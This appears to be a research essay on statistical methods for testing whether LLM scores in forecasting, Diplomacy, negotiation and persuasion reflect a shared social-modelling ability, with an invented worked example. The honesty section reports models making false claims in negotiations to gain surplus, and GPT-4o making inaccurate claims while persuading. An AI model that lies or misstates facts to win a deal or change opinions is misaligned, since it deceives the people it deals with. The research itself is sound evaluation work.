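A model could also make up for not understanding the listener by making many claims. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of persuading a particular person. A model that makes 37 claims has an 85% chance of including at least one that works. A model that understands the listener well enough to choose claims with a 15% chance each needs only 12 to do as well. The two models would get similar persuasion scores, although only the second is good at social modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why making more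 claims is more persuasive, but they can't distinguish it from the alternatives with their data.

The best persuasion score for our comparison would therefore come from a test that limits every model to short messages, as in the slowed-down condition, so that models are less able to substitute volume for understanding. An evaluator could also measure tailoring directly by giving the model either the listener's own reasons or another participant's, chosen at random, and comparing the effects. But the 2025 estimate of personalisation needed about 91,000 conversations for a margin of 0.21 points. A margin twice as wide would still take around 23,000, and nobody is likely to pay for that many conversations per model.

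Even an ordinary persuasion score is expensive. The comparisons with human persuaders used roughly a thousand conversations per human group and had margins of about 1.5 points. If participants earn £12 an hour and each conversation takes 14 minutes, paying them for a thousand conversations costs £2,800 per model, or £84,000 for thirty models.

Evaluators should score a model's effects on attitudes and behaviour separately, because a model that changes opinions may not get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested models on real petitions and donations and report a rise of 19.7 percentage points in petition signing. The study with the debaters cites that work in noting that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective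 at getting people to act politically.

### Refusals and honesty

A model can also score badly because it refuses the task. Suppose a model shifts opinions by an average of 12 points when it argues, but refuses to argue in a quarter of conversations and has no effect in those. Its overall average is 9 points, so it ranks below a weaker persuader that never refuses and averages 10. Forecasting questions probably provoke fewer refusals, so refusals would weaken the correlation between forecasting and persuasion scores even if both depended on the same ability.

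Published rankings can hide how often models refuse to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and dropped any that were unreliable, agreed to impossible deals or failed a trial negotiation. They then removed models for further problems, including refusing to negotiate. This was reasonable for a leaderboard, but it means we can't use their results to estimate how common refusals are.

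An evaluator should report the refusal rate separately. If any model refuses a topic, it is better to drop that topic for every model. Otherwise, a model that refused the hardest topics would have an unfair advantage. Developers can also test a version of the model from before they trained it to refuse.

Honesty could lower scores too, though the evidence from negotiation suggests a small effect. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to check the transcripts for false factual claims, and found them in about 40% of Gemini-3-Pro's messages and 11% of Grok-4's. They describe lying as strongly associated with a larger share of the surplus, but they estimate that a model that lied in every message would take only 3.2 percentage points more than one that never lied. By that estimate, the difference in how often Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 lied corresponds to less than 1 percentage point.

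Honesty may lower a model's score more in persuasion tests. When prompted to use facts, GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Inaccuracy does not seem to make claims more persuasive, because telling another model to invent information did not increase its effect. But a more careful model might leave out the inaccurate 38% without finding true claims to replace them. If each claim is worth 0.3 points, that model would lose about 3 points, roughly the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, even if it understood its listeners just as well.

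## Computing the correlations and what has been published

Once an evaluator has chosen a score for each test, the results fit in a small table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Computing the correlations between the columns takes minutes. It is harder to fill in the table properly and to avoid drawing overly strong conclusions from a dozen models.

### Filling in the table

Each row should be one exact model version with one reasoning setting, because the setting can matter as much as the model. On a leaderboard of mostly 2025 models in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.03 and ranked 13th of 18 entries. With a high reasoning setting, it scored 14.91 and ranked 4th. For GPT-5, the high setting made almost no difference (13.59 against 13.71), so an evaluator can't correct for mismatched settings by adding a fixed amount.

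Public tables rarely share enough models to estimate a correlation precisely. Only six of PieArena's thirteen negotiators appear on that leaderboard, as do only two of the twelve models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy table. With six models, a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9. The worked example below therefore uses invented scores.

Higher should mean better on every score. A lower Brier score is better, so it needs reversing, and an easy method is to subtract it from 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes ForecastBench's Brier Index, which is already higher for better forecasts. Reversing that index would flip the sign of the correlation without changing its size.

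ForecastBench scores should all come from the same leaderboard on the same day. This is because the index shifts over time and, as Dominus notes, the baseline leaderboard estimates the difficulty of market questions from the forecasters' results, not from the market's error.

Evaluators should leave missing cells empty and explain why they are missing. In ForecastBench's original design, a model that failed to answer a market question received the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues did this so that nobody would gain by copying prices from the market's website, but a model that skipped every market question would have scored as well as the crowd on those questions. They report that the top models answered every question, so the rule could mainly have raised the scores of weaker ones.

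### A worked example with invented scores

Four developers, A to D, have nine models between them. Each model has a Brier score on social questions and an average score in no-press Diplomacy.

| Model | Brier score | 0.25 − Brier | Forecasting rank | Diplomacy score | Diplomacy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 31 | 7 |
| B1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
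| B2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| C1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 4 | 33 | 5 |
| C2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 3 | 32 | 6 |
| D1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| D2 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 5 | 37 | 3 |
| D3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | – | missing | – |

D3 crashed in most of its games, so the calculation excludes it and ranks only the other eight models. The published table should still include D3, because a model that can't finish its games may well be a poor player, and excluding it could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

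When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation comes from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 18 / (8 × 63) = 0.79

For Pearson's correlation, we take each model's distance from the average on both tests. With forecasting scores in hundredths, the products of these distances add up to 53, and their squares add up to 42 for forecasting and 120 for Diplomacy:

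*r* = 53 / √(42 × 120) = 0.75

It is worth reporting both. If they differ a lot, one or two extreme models are often responsible.

Fisher's method gives an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result. It converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), a scale on which the errors are roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and converts the two limits back. Here *z* is 0.97 and the margin is 0.88, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.95.

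Even that wide interval is too narrow, because it treats the eight models as unrelated. Each developer's two models have nearly the same scores, so there are only about four independent results. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole families. This means drawing four developers at random, allowing repeats, including both of a developer's models each time it is drawn, and computing the correlation. Across all 256 possible draws, the middle 95% of the correlations run from −0.87 to 1.00. A draw that mixes only C and D gives a negative correlation, because C's models forecast better than D's but play worse.

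Resampling is crude with so few families, so it also helps to leave out one developer at a time. Pearson's correlation is 0.33 without developer B and 0.95 without developer C. An evaluator who can test two more models would learn more from models from two new developers than from A3 and B3.

### Correlations with general measures

Most of the published correlations for Diplomacy and forecasting are between a test and a general measure such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The votes produce a rating for each model.

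Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.651 between Diplomacy scores and Arena ratings. They mention 13 models, but their table lists 12. Those 12 give the same Pearson correlation to two decimal places and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation, using Fisher's method, is 0.12 to 0.89 with 12 models (0.16 to 0.88 with 13), so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

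The result also depends heavily on one developer. Meta's two Llama models played much better than expected from their Arena ratings, and without them the correlation rises to 0.92. The higher figure isn't necessarily the better estimate, because there is no good reason to exclude Meta.

For forecasting, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between Brier scores and Arena ratings (p = 0.003), and −0.67 between Brier scores and the logarithm of estimated training compute (p = 0.046). Lower Brier scores are better, so models with higher Arena ratings or more training compute tended to forecast better. The paper doesn't state how many models each correlation includes, but the p values are consistent with all 17 tested models for Arena ratings and about nine for training compute.

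These forecasting scores also have a problem, because seven of the eight language-model entries in the paper's top ten had the market price or a similar reference value in their prompts. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how well models used a number they were given.

The table lists all these correlations, signed so that a positive number means models that do better on one measure tend to do better on the other. It also includes the two correlations that Lee and colleagues found for forecasts about the strategy game Freeciv. The confidence intervals use Fisher's z-transformation.

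| Scores compared | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and Chatbot Arena | 12 | 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.89 |
| ForecastBench and Chatbot Arena | probably 17 | 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.87 |
| ForecastBench and training compute | about 9 | 0.67 | 0.01 to 0.92 |
| Freeciv forecasts and ForecastBench | 30 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Freeciv forecasts and Epoch Capabilities Index | 30 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.72 |

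None of these correlations compares forecasting with success at a strategy game, negotiation or persuasion. It is tempting to reason that if forecasting and Diplomacy both go with Arena ratings, they must go with each other, but this doesn't follow. If the correlations with Arena were exactly 0.68 and 0.65 in the same set of models, the correlation between forecasting and Diplomacy could lie anywhere in this range:

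0.68 × 0.65 ± √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.65²)) = 0.44 ± 0.56

That range is −0.12 to 1.00, which rules out almost nothing except a clearly negative relationship. The actual evidence is weaker still, because none of the 12 models in the Diplomacy table is among the 17 that Karger and colleagues tested.

A correlation of this size is also a poor guide to individual models. Karger and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that a model would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1406 (95% interval 1346 to 1633). o3 is rated 1451 in the Diplomacy table, yet Bastani and colleagues found superforecasters ahead of every model in October 2025. That finding is consistent with the interval, but the interval is nearly 300 points wide, which covers most of the difference between a mediocre model and an excellent one.

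### Games, benchmarks and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question of social skill in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. They tested eight open-weight models from four families on dialogue games, two general benchmarks (MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and measures of separate abilities such as working memory and theory of mind.

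They used Kendall's tau, which suits very small samples. It measures how often two tests rank pairs of models in the same order. Eight models make 28 pairs, so if the tests agree on 19 pairs and disagree on 9, tau is (19 − 9) / 28 = 0.36. Tau is usually smaller than Pearson's correlation for the same data, as Momentè and colleagues also found. In normally distributed data, a tau of 0.36 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.54, so tau and Pearson values shouldn't appear side by side in a table.

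One of the games, Private/Shared, tests something very like social modelling. The model plays a customer who fills in a form with a service agent, and has to keep track of which facts the agent already knows. These are some of the results:

| Test | Private/Shared | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Theory of mind | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Social commonsense reasoning | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

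The other two social tests undercut the top row, which on its own looks like excellent evidence for a social ability separate from general capability. The theory-of-mind test, in which a model must say what a character in a story is aware of, should be the closest match to this game, but it correlated with the game no better than with BBH. The test of social commonsense correlated negatively with every game and benchmark in the matrix. If all three tests measure one social ability, their correlations with the other scores should be much more similar.

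Chance likely explains much of this. The full matrix has 84 correlations, so about four would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the measures were related. Momentè and colleagues say the finding that games correlate more strongly with social skills is speculative, which seems right. Most of the games are also either cooperative, such as helping a partner guess a word, or solitary, so even a solid result would be weak evidence about bargaining with an opponent.

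### How noise shrinks a correlation

Noisy tests make a real relationship look weaker. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated to each other, the effect, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose forecasting and negotiation skill truly correlate at 0.70, the forecasting test has a reliability of 0.8 and the negotiation test has a reliability of 0.5. The evaluator should expect an observed correlation of 0.70 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44. Somebody who didn't know the reliabilities might conclude that the two skills are only weakly related.

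Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting each model's games at random into two halves and correlating the models' scores on one half with their scores on the other. This correlation understates the reliability of the whole test, because each half has only half the games. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at *h*, the reliability of the whole test is 2*h* / (1 + *h*), so a correlation of 0.33 gives a reliability of about 0.5.

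Playing *k* times as many games changes a test's reliability from *R* to *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). With four times as many games, the negotiation test's reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected correlation from 0.44 to 0.56.

More games also reduce the number of models needed. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation significantly different from zero, an evaluator needs about 14 unrelated models if the expected correlation is 0.70, 23 if it is 0.56 and 38 if it is 0.44. There may not be 38 suitable models, and they certainly wouldn't be unrelated, so most evaluators will find it easier to run more games.

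Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it also magnifies the uncertainty. If 12 models give a correlation of 0.44, Fisher's interval is −0.18 to 0.81. Dividing by √(0.8 × 0.5) turns that into −0.28 to 1.28, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected figure is a useful rough guide to how strong the correlation might be without noise, but any report should give the uncorrected figure first. The correction is also inaccurate if the errors in the two scores are related, for example because the same formatting fault lowers both.

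### How the choice of models changes the answer

Mixing old, weak models with new, strong ones inflates a correlation. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models from 2024 and ten from 2026. Within each group, forecasting and negotiation scores are unrelated, but the newer models score three within-group standard deviations higher on both tests. The correlation across all twenty models would be about 0.69. That figure would be accurate for the twenty models together, but it would come entirely from progress between 2024 and 2026, and forecasting scores wouldn't help predict which of the 2026 models negotiates best.

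The published correlation between Diplomacy scores and Arena ratings seems to come mostly from the difference between two groups of models. Five of the twelve models have Arena ratings of 1396 or more and average 39.2 points in Diplomacy, while the other seven have ratings of 1349 or less and average 33.5. Scores and ratings correlate at 0.72 within the higher-rated group and at −0.53 within the lower-rated group, though with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. If we measure each model's score and rating from its own group's average, the overall correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.00. I would not make much of the exact zero, since it depends on where we divide the models.

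Testing only frontier models has the opposite effect. If the correlation is *r* across all models, and an evaluator picks models whose forecasting scores have only a fraction *u* of the full standard deviation, the expected correlation is:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.70 and half the usual spread, this comes to 0.44. The drop is the same as in the attenuation example, but here it can occur even if both tests are perfectly reliable.

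A narrow sample also makes the noise problem worse, because the models differ less while the measurement errors stay the same size. Scores from the Diplomacy harness had a reliability of about 0.92 across all twelve models but effectively zero among the top six. An evaluator who compared forecasting and Diplomacy scores in those six would probably find no correlation even if the two abilities were related.

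A test's maximum score can narrow the spread of models' scores in the same way. Zhu and colleagues report the joint gains of eight models in the SnyderMed negotiation, with and without a harness that prompts a model to consider the other side. Without this prompting, scores ranged from 75% to 96% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With it, they ranged from 86% to 97%, and the standard deviation fell to 3.8 points. GPT-5 gained only one point because it was already close to the maximum, while Grok-3 gained nearly eleven. The extra prompting brings out more of the models' ability but leaves less variation to correlate with other measures.

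Forecasting scores at the frontier are also close together. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the 95% intervals of many leading ForecastBench submissions overlapped substantially. The remaining differences may come more from the harness, the software built around the model, than from the model itself. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tournaments, the main difference between bots in the first four quarters was whether they used a frontier model. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 developers who answered a survey used one, and differences between harnesses began to show only then. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* draws the same conclusion from that season.

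Which sample to use depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a new frontier model's forecasting score predicts its negotiating ability needs the correlation among models of about the same strength, even though it will be smaller and harder to estimate. A researcher asking whether the two skills have improved together can use models from several years. The safest course is to choose the models before seeing any scores, then report the correlation across all of them and within each generation.

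## Ruling out general capability and shared test format

Suppose an evaluator picks the models carefully, runs enough games, and finds a correlation of 0.70 between scores in forecasting and in no-press Diplomacy. A shared ability to model people would explain this correlation, but either general capability or shared test format could also produce it alone. Better models tend to be better at everything, and both tests may reward models for handling long prompts and strict answer layouts.

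### How closely unrelated tests agree

A correlation of 0.70 is about what we should expect between any two benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set from its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's page is inconsistent about these figures. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the same-category and different-category medians.

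The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 gives a rough idea of how large a difference to expect. Forecasting and negotiation scores should correlate only about 0.1 more strongly with each other than with scores on an unrelated test if social modelling is about as distinct from other abilities as mathematics is from coding. Evaluators therefore need a study that can detect a difference this small.

Epoch AI also warns that some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and that some benchmarks cover models released years apart, which inflates the correlations.

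Factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many test scores, gives a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If all ten benchmarks depended on that factor equally, each would correlate with it at √0.75, or 0.87, and any two would correlate at 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median.

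In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether this common dimension is changing. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his core benchmarks, and one component accounted for 90% of the variance in those results. In people, one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of cognitive tests.

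Part of the 90% comes from progress over time. When Krakauer removed the release-date trend from each benchmark, the 90% fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Controlling for release date is therefore worthwhile, but most of the agreement remains.

Krakauer found that the common dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from the next six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example in models that reason at length before answering. If he is right, general capability should be a weaker rival explanation when the models tested are newer.

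But each period had only seven models. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, a fall that large would be less than one standard error. Krakauer also found no statistically significant second dimension in any period he could test.

### Is the common factor just model size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that general factors often stand in for model size and are not capabilities. If the common factor were just size, an evaluator could control for it by looking up each model's number of parameters (the values that training sets). Psychologists' methods don't include such a variable, because people have no published design parameter that predicts how well they will do on most tests.

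Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. A curve based on model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed for the S-shaped relationship between ability and test scores, two large factors and a smaller third replaced the dominant one. The two large factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

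This is good evidence that size matters a lot, but not that the general factor is only size. The same curve leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor also split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, when he adjusted for the S-shape without controlling for size, so the split seems to come mainly from that adjustment.

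Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and also found a dominant general factor that rises with model size. Who submitted a model and how well they documented it accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, and the model's architecture for about 4%. Two models of the same size can evidently differ in general capability because one team had better data or trained its model better.

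For our purposes, model size is a poor substitute for general capability. Controlling for size would not remove the agreement between scores that comes from better data and training. Developers also rarely publish the size of their closed models, which include most of the strongest ones. An index built from many benchmarks is a better control, though it has its own problems.

### Holding general capability constant

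To compute a partial correlation, the evaluator predicts each model's forecasting score from its general capability, does the same for its Diplomacy score, and correlates the two sets of errors. A positive result means that models that forecast better than their general capability would suggest also tend to play better than it would suggest. With F for forecasting, D for Diplomacy and G for general capability, the formula is:

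partial *r* = (*r*(F,D) − *r*(F,G) × *r*(D,G)) / √((1 − *r*(F,G)²) × (1 − *r*(D,G)²))

Suppose forecasting and Diplomacy correlate at 0.70, and each correlates with general capability at 0.80. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so there is only 0.06 left to explain:

partial *r* = (0.70 − 0.64) / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17

The partial correlation depends heavily on the correlations with general capability. It would be 0.41 if they were 0.70 instead of 0.80, and −0.08 if they were 0.85. With a few dozen models, an evaluator can't estimate these correlations precisely enough to tell such cases apart.

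Testing only a few models also leaves the partial correlation very uncertain. With twenty unrelated models, Fisher's 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.17 runs from −0.31 to 0.58 (the formula subtracts one from the number of models because there is one control variable). An evaluator would need about 280 unrelated models for an 80% chance of finding a partial correlation of 0.17 significantly different from zero, and about 48 for a partial correlation of 0.40.

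The forecasts about the strategy game Freeciv that Lee and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what real data might show. Those forecasts correlated at 0.43 with ForecastBench scores and at 0.48 with Epoch AI's capability index. If ForecastBench scores correlate with the index at 0.68, as they did with Chatbot Arena ratings in an older set of models, the partial correlation between the two forecasting tests, controlling for the index, would be only 0.16. This is just an illustration, because the 0.68 comes from a different measure and older models, but 0.16 is low for two tests that both measure forecasting.

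### When the correction removes too little

Evaluators can't observe general capability directly, so they have to use an index of it. If the index is at all noisy, controlling for it leaves some general capability in both scores, which makes them correlate.

Suppose forecasting and Diplomacy have nothing in common except general capability, and each correlates with its true value at 0.80. They then correlate with each other at 0.64. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, each test correlates with it at only 0.80 × √0.8 = 0.72, because of attenuation. The partial correlation should be zero, but the evaluator gets:

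partial *r* = (0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.26

That is larger than the 0.17 in the previous example, and social modelling contributes nothing to it. The table shows how quickly the problem grows as the index gets noisier.

| Reliability of the index | Spurious partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |

Averaging many benchmarks gives a more reliable control than using one. If benchmarks typically correlate with one another at about 0.73, a single benchmark has a reliability of roughly 0.73 as a measure of what they have in common, and an average of ten has a reliability of about 0.96. In the same example, controlling for the average of ten instead of a single benchmark would reduce the spurious partial correlation from 0.32 to 0.06.

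An evaluator can also correct each test's correlation with the index for noise in the index before using the formula. If the index in the first example had a reliability of 0.8, this correction would change the partial correlation from 0.17 to −0.50. I would report the result for several plausible reliabilities instead of a single corrected figure.

Reliability is probably worst among the strongest models, which matter most here. Hardy and colleagues found that, across all models, the leaderboard's ranking correlated at 0.86 with a ranking by their estimate of the general factor. But only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

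Scores on many tests follow the S-shaped relationship that Kearns allowed for, flattening out near the top and bottom of the scale. If an evaluator subtracts a straight line from this curve, some of the curve is left over, and two tests with similar curves will have similar leftovers. Converting the scores to ranks or log-odds first reduces this problem.

Finally, the index should not include the tests that the evaluator wants to compare, because removing their common component can itself create negative correlations between them. Krakauer removed the common component from his five benchmarks and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders. He concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but his method would give nearly the same average whatever the models are like. His component weighted the benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it was much like subtracting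 each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, and if they are equally variable, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

The individual correlations are more informative than that average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. But an evaluator who built an index from forecasting, Diplomacy, negotiation, persuasion and one mathematics test would lower all the correlations in the same way, and could easily conclude that models that forecast well tend to negotiate badly.

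### When the correction removes too much

A deeper objection to partial correlations is that holding general capability constant may remove most of the differences in social modelling that the evaluator wants to study. Language models learn from text written by people, much of it about what other people want. Bigger training runs may therefore improve social modelling along with general capability, and better social modelling may improve both forecasts and Diplomacy play.

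Suppose forecasting and Diplomacy scores depend only on social modelling and noise. Each score correlates with social modelling at 0.837, and social modelling correlates with general capability at 0.956. The two scores then correlate with each other at 0.837² = 0.70, and with general capability at 0.837 × 0.956 = 0.80. These are the same three correlations as in the first example, so the partial correlation is again 0.17, even though social modelling now accounts for all of the agreement between the tests. We therefore can't use these three correlations alone to tell this case from one in which general capability accounts for nearly all of the agreement.

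The best reply is to add comparison tests that involve no people, most obviously mathematics. If Diplomacy scores correlate at 0.70 with both social forecasting and mathematics, there is no reason to credit social modelling. If the correlation with mathematics is only 0.50, social forecasting and Diplomacy have something in common that mathematics lacks. This comparison doesn't subtract anything, so it can't remove social modelling by accident. But if the two abilities rise together as closely as in the last example, mathematics will correlate with Diplomacy nearly as strongly as social forecasting does, and no study of correlations will separate them.

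The comparison test needs to be about as reliable as the forecasting test. Mathematics benchmarks have clear right answers and often hundreds of questions, so their scores may contain less noise than forecasting scores. Mathematics scores could then correlate with Diplomacy scores as strongly as social forecasting scores do, even if the true relationship between mathematics and Diplomacy were weaker.

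The comparison also needs many models, but a well-chosen comparison test reduces the number. Suppose the true correlations with Diplomacy are 0.70 for social forecasting and 0.50 for the comparison test. If the comparison test is mathematics and correlates with social forecasting at 0.60, an evaluator needs about 88 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it is a set of non-social forecasting questions and correlates with social forecasting at 0.80, about 47 are enough. The higher correlation helps because chance variation in one forecasting score tends to appear in the other too, and so cancels out in the comparison. This is another reason to score social and non-social questions separately. Both sets can also use the same prompts and scoring rule.

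Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the subject completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, but at only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. We would hope to find this contrast, because it suggests that a specific ability can be detected alongside the general factor if the tests are similar enough. However, the 0.87 correlation comes from six models and has a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.99, so the contrast could be partly luck.

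### Agreement that comes from the format

Controlling for general capability does not rule out method effects, because a model may be good at following answer layouts for reasons largely unrelated to its overall capability. Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from what was specific to each benchmark. The part specific to an instruction-following test had almost no relationship with model size, but it was much higher in models tuned to follow instructions.

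Skill at handling strict layouts can substantially inflate the correlation between two tests, even if it affects each score only modestly. Suppose forecasting and Diplomacy scores each correlate at 0.80 with general capability and at 0.40 with a layout skill that is uncorrelated with general capability. The two scores then correlate with each other at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Controlling perfectly for general capability leaves a partial correlation of 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44, all of it due to the layout skill.

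Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a way of detecting this. It is a table of the correlations between all the scores, which are of four kinds (the examples come from the 1934 study of schoolchildren):

- **Same trait, same method.** These are reliabilities, and they should be the highest in the table.
- **Same trait, different methods**, such as courtesy by ratings and courtesy by word association. These show convergent validity.
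- **Different traits, same method**, such as ratings of courtesy and ratings of honesty. If these are high, the method may be responsible.
- **Different traits, different methods.** These should be the lowest, because the scores share neither.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models and four whose results seemed to depend on how the prompt was laid out, which left 48.

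To compare concept with format, they used the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each concept had benchmarks in more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. They then tested whether pairs of benchmarks agreed more closely when they shared a concept or a format. Both predicted closer agreement, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept.

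When Desai and colleagues sorted test formats into only two groups, those graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests graded by a language model.

These coefficients probably don't carry over to other tests. The benchmarks came from many teams, and nobody designed them so that every concept appeared in every format, so some of the apparent effect of format could come from differences in what the tests cover. All the tasks also involved a single question and answer, with no games or conversations. But the result is strong enough that an evaluator should assume format matters until there is evidence that it doesn't.

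Other evidence points the same way. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a text version of Raven's matrices in two formats, with the same 200 items in each. This is the percentage of items that three of the models got right:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models in one format and first in the other. A study that used multiple choice for one test and free answers for another could therefore produce a low correlation even if both tests measured the same thing. Using the same format for both tests can also make unrelated abilities appear correlated.

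Desai and colleagues also found that many capability concepts were hard to tell apart. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks of the same kind correlated with each other. To check this, the researchers predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

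If knowledge and reasoning are this hard to separate, social modelling may be too. But the method can detect real differences. Using separate scores for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones gave an improvement of 0.062, far more than for any other pair of concepts. Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability, but suggest that future work do so by removing the main component of the correlations. With 48 benchmarks, the forced negative correlation that affected Krakauer's analysis would average only about −0.02.

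Their check on individual benchmarks is worth copying. BBQ is supposed to measure bias. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which one is strong, and the correct answer is that we can't tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

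A negotiation test could have the same problem. In PieArena, some models had trouble calculating what a deal was worth to them, so negotiation scores might correlate more strongly with arithmetic ability than with other social tests. An evaluator can check this by comparing the negotiation score's average correlation with social tests to its average correlation with mathematics and logic tests. If the second is higher, the negotiation score is a poor measure of social modelling, even if the scenario looks social.

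### A matrix for forecasting, games and dialogue

To apply Campbell and Fiske's idea to political strategy, the evaluator needs tests with social and non-social content in each of several formats. This is one possible set:

| | Question-answering | Game | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social** | Forecast decisions by identifiable people or organisations | No-press Diplomacy against active opponents | Negotiation over several issues |
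| **Non-social** | Forecast rainfall, river levels and share indices | Diplomacy against opponents that never move | Find the fault in a machine by questioning an automated monitor |

The non-social dialogue test is the hardest to design. The monitor should answer truthfully and have no aims of its own, so that the model has to ask good questions and remember the answers but doesn't have to understand anyone. Full-press Diplomacy doesn't belong in the table because it mixes a game with dialogue. Persuasion could be a second social test in the dialogue column.

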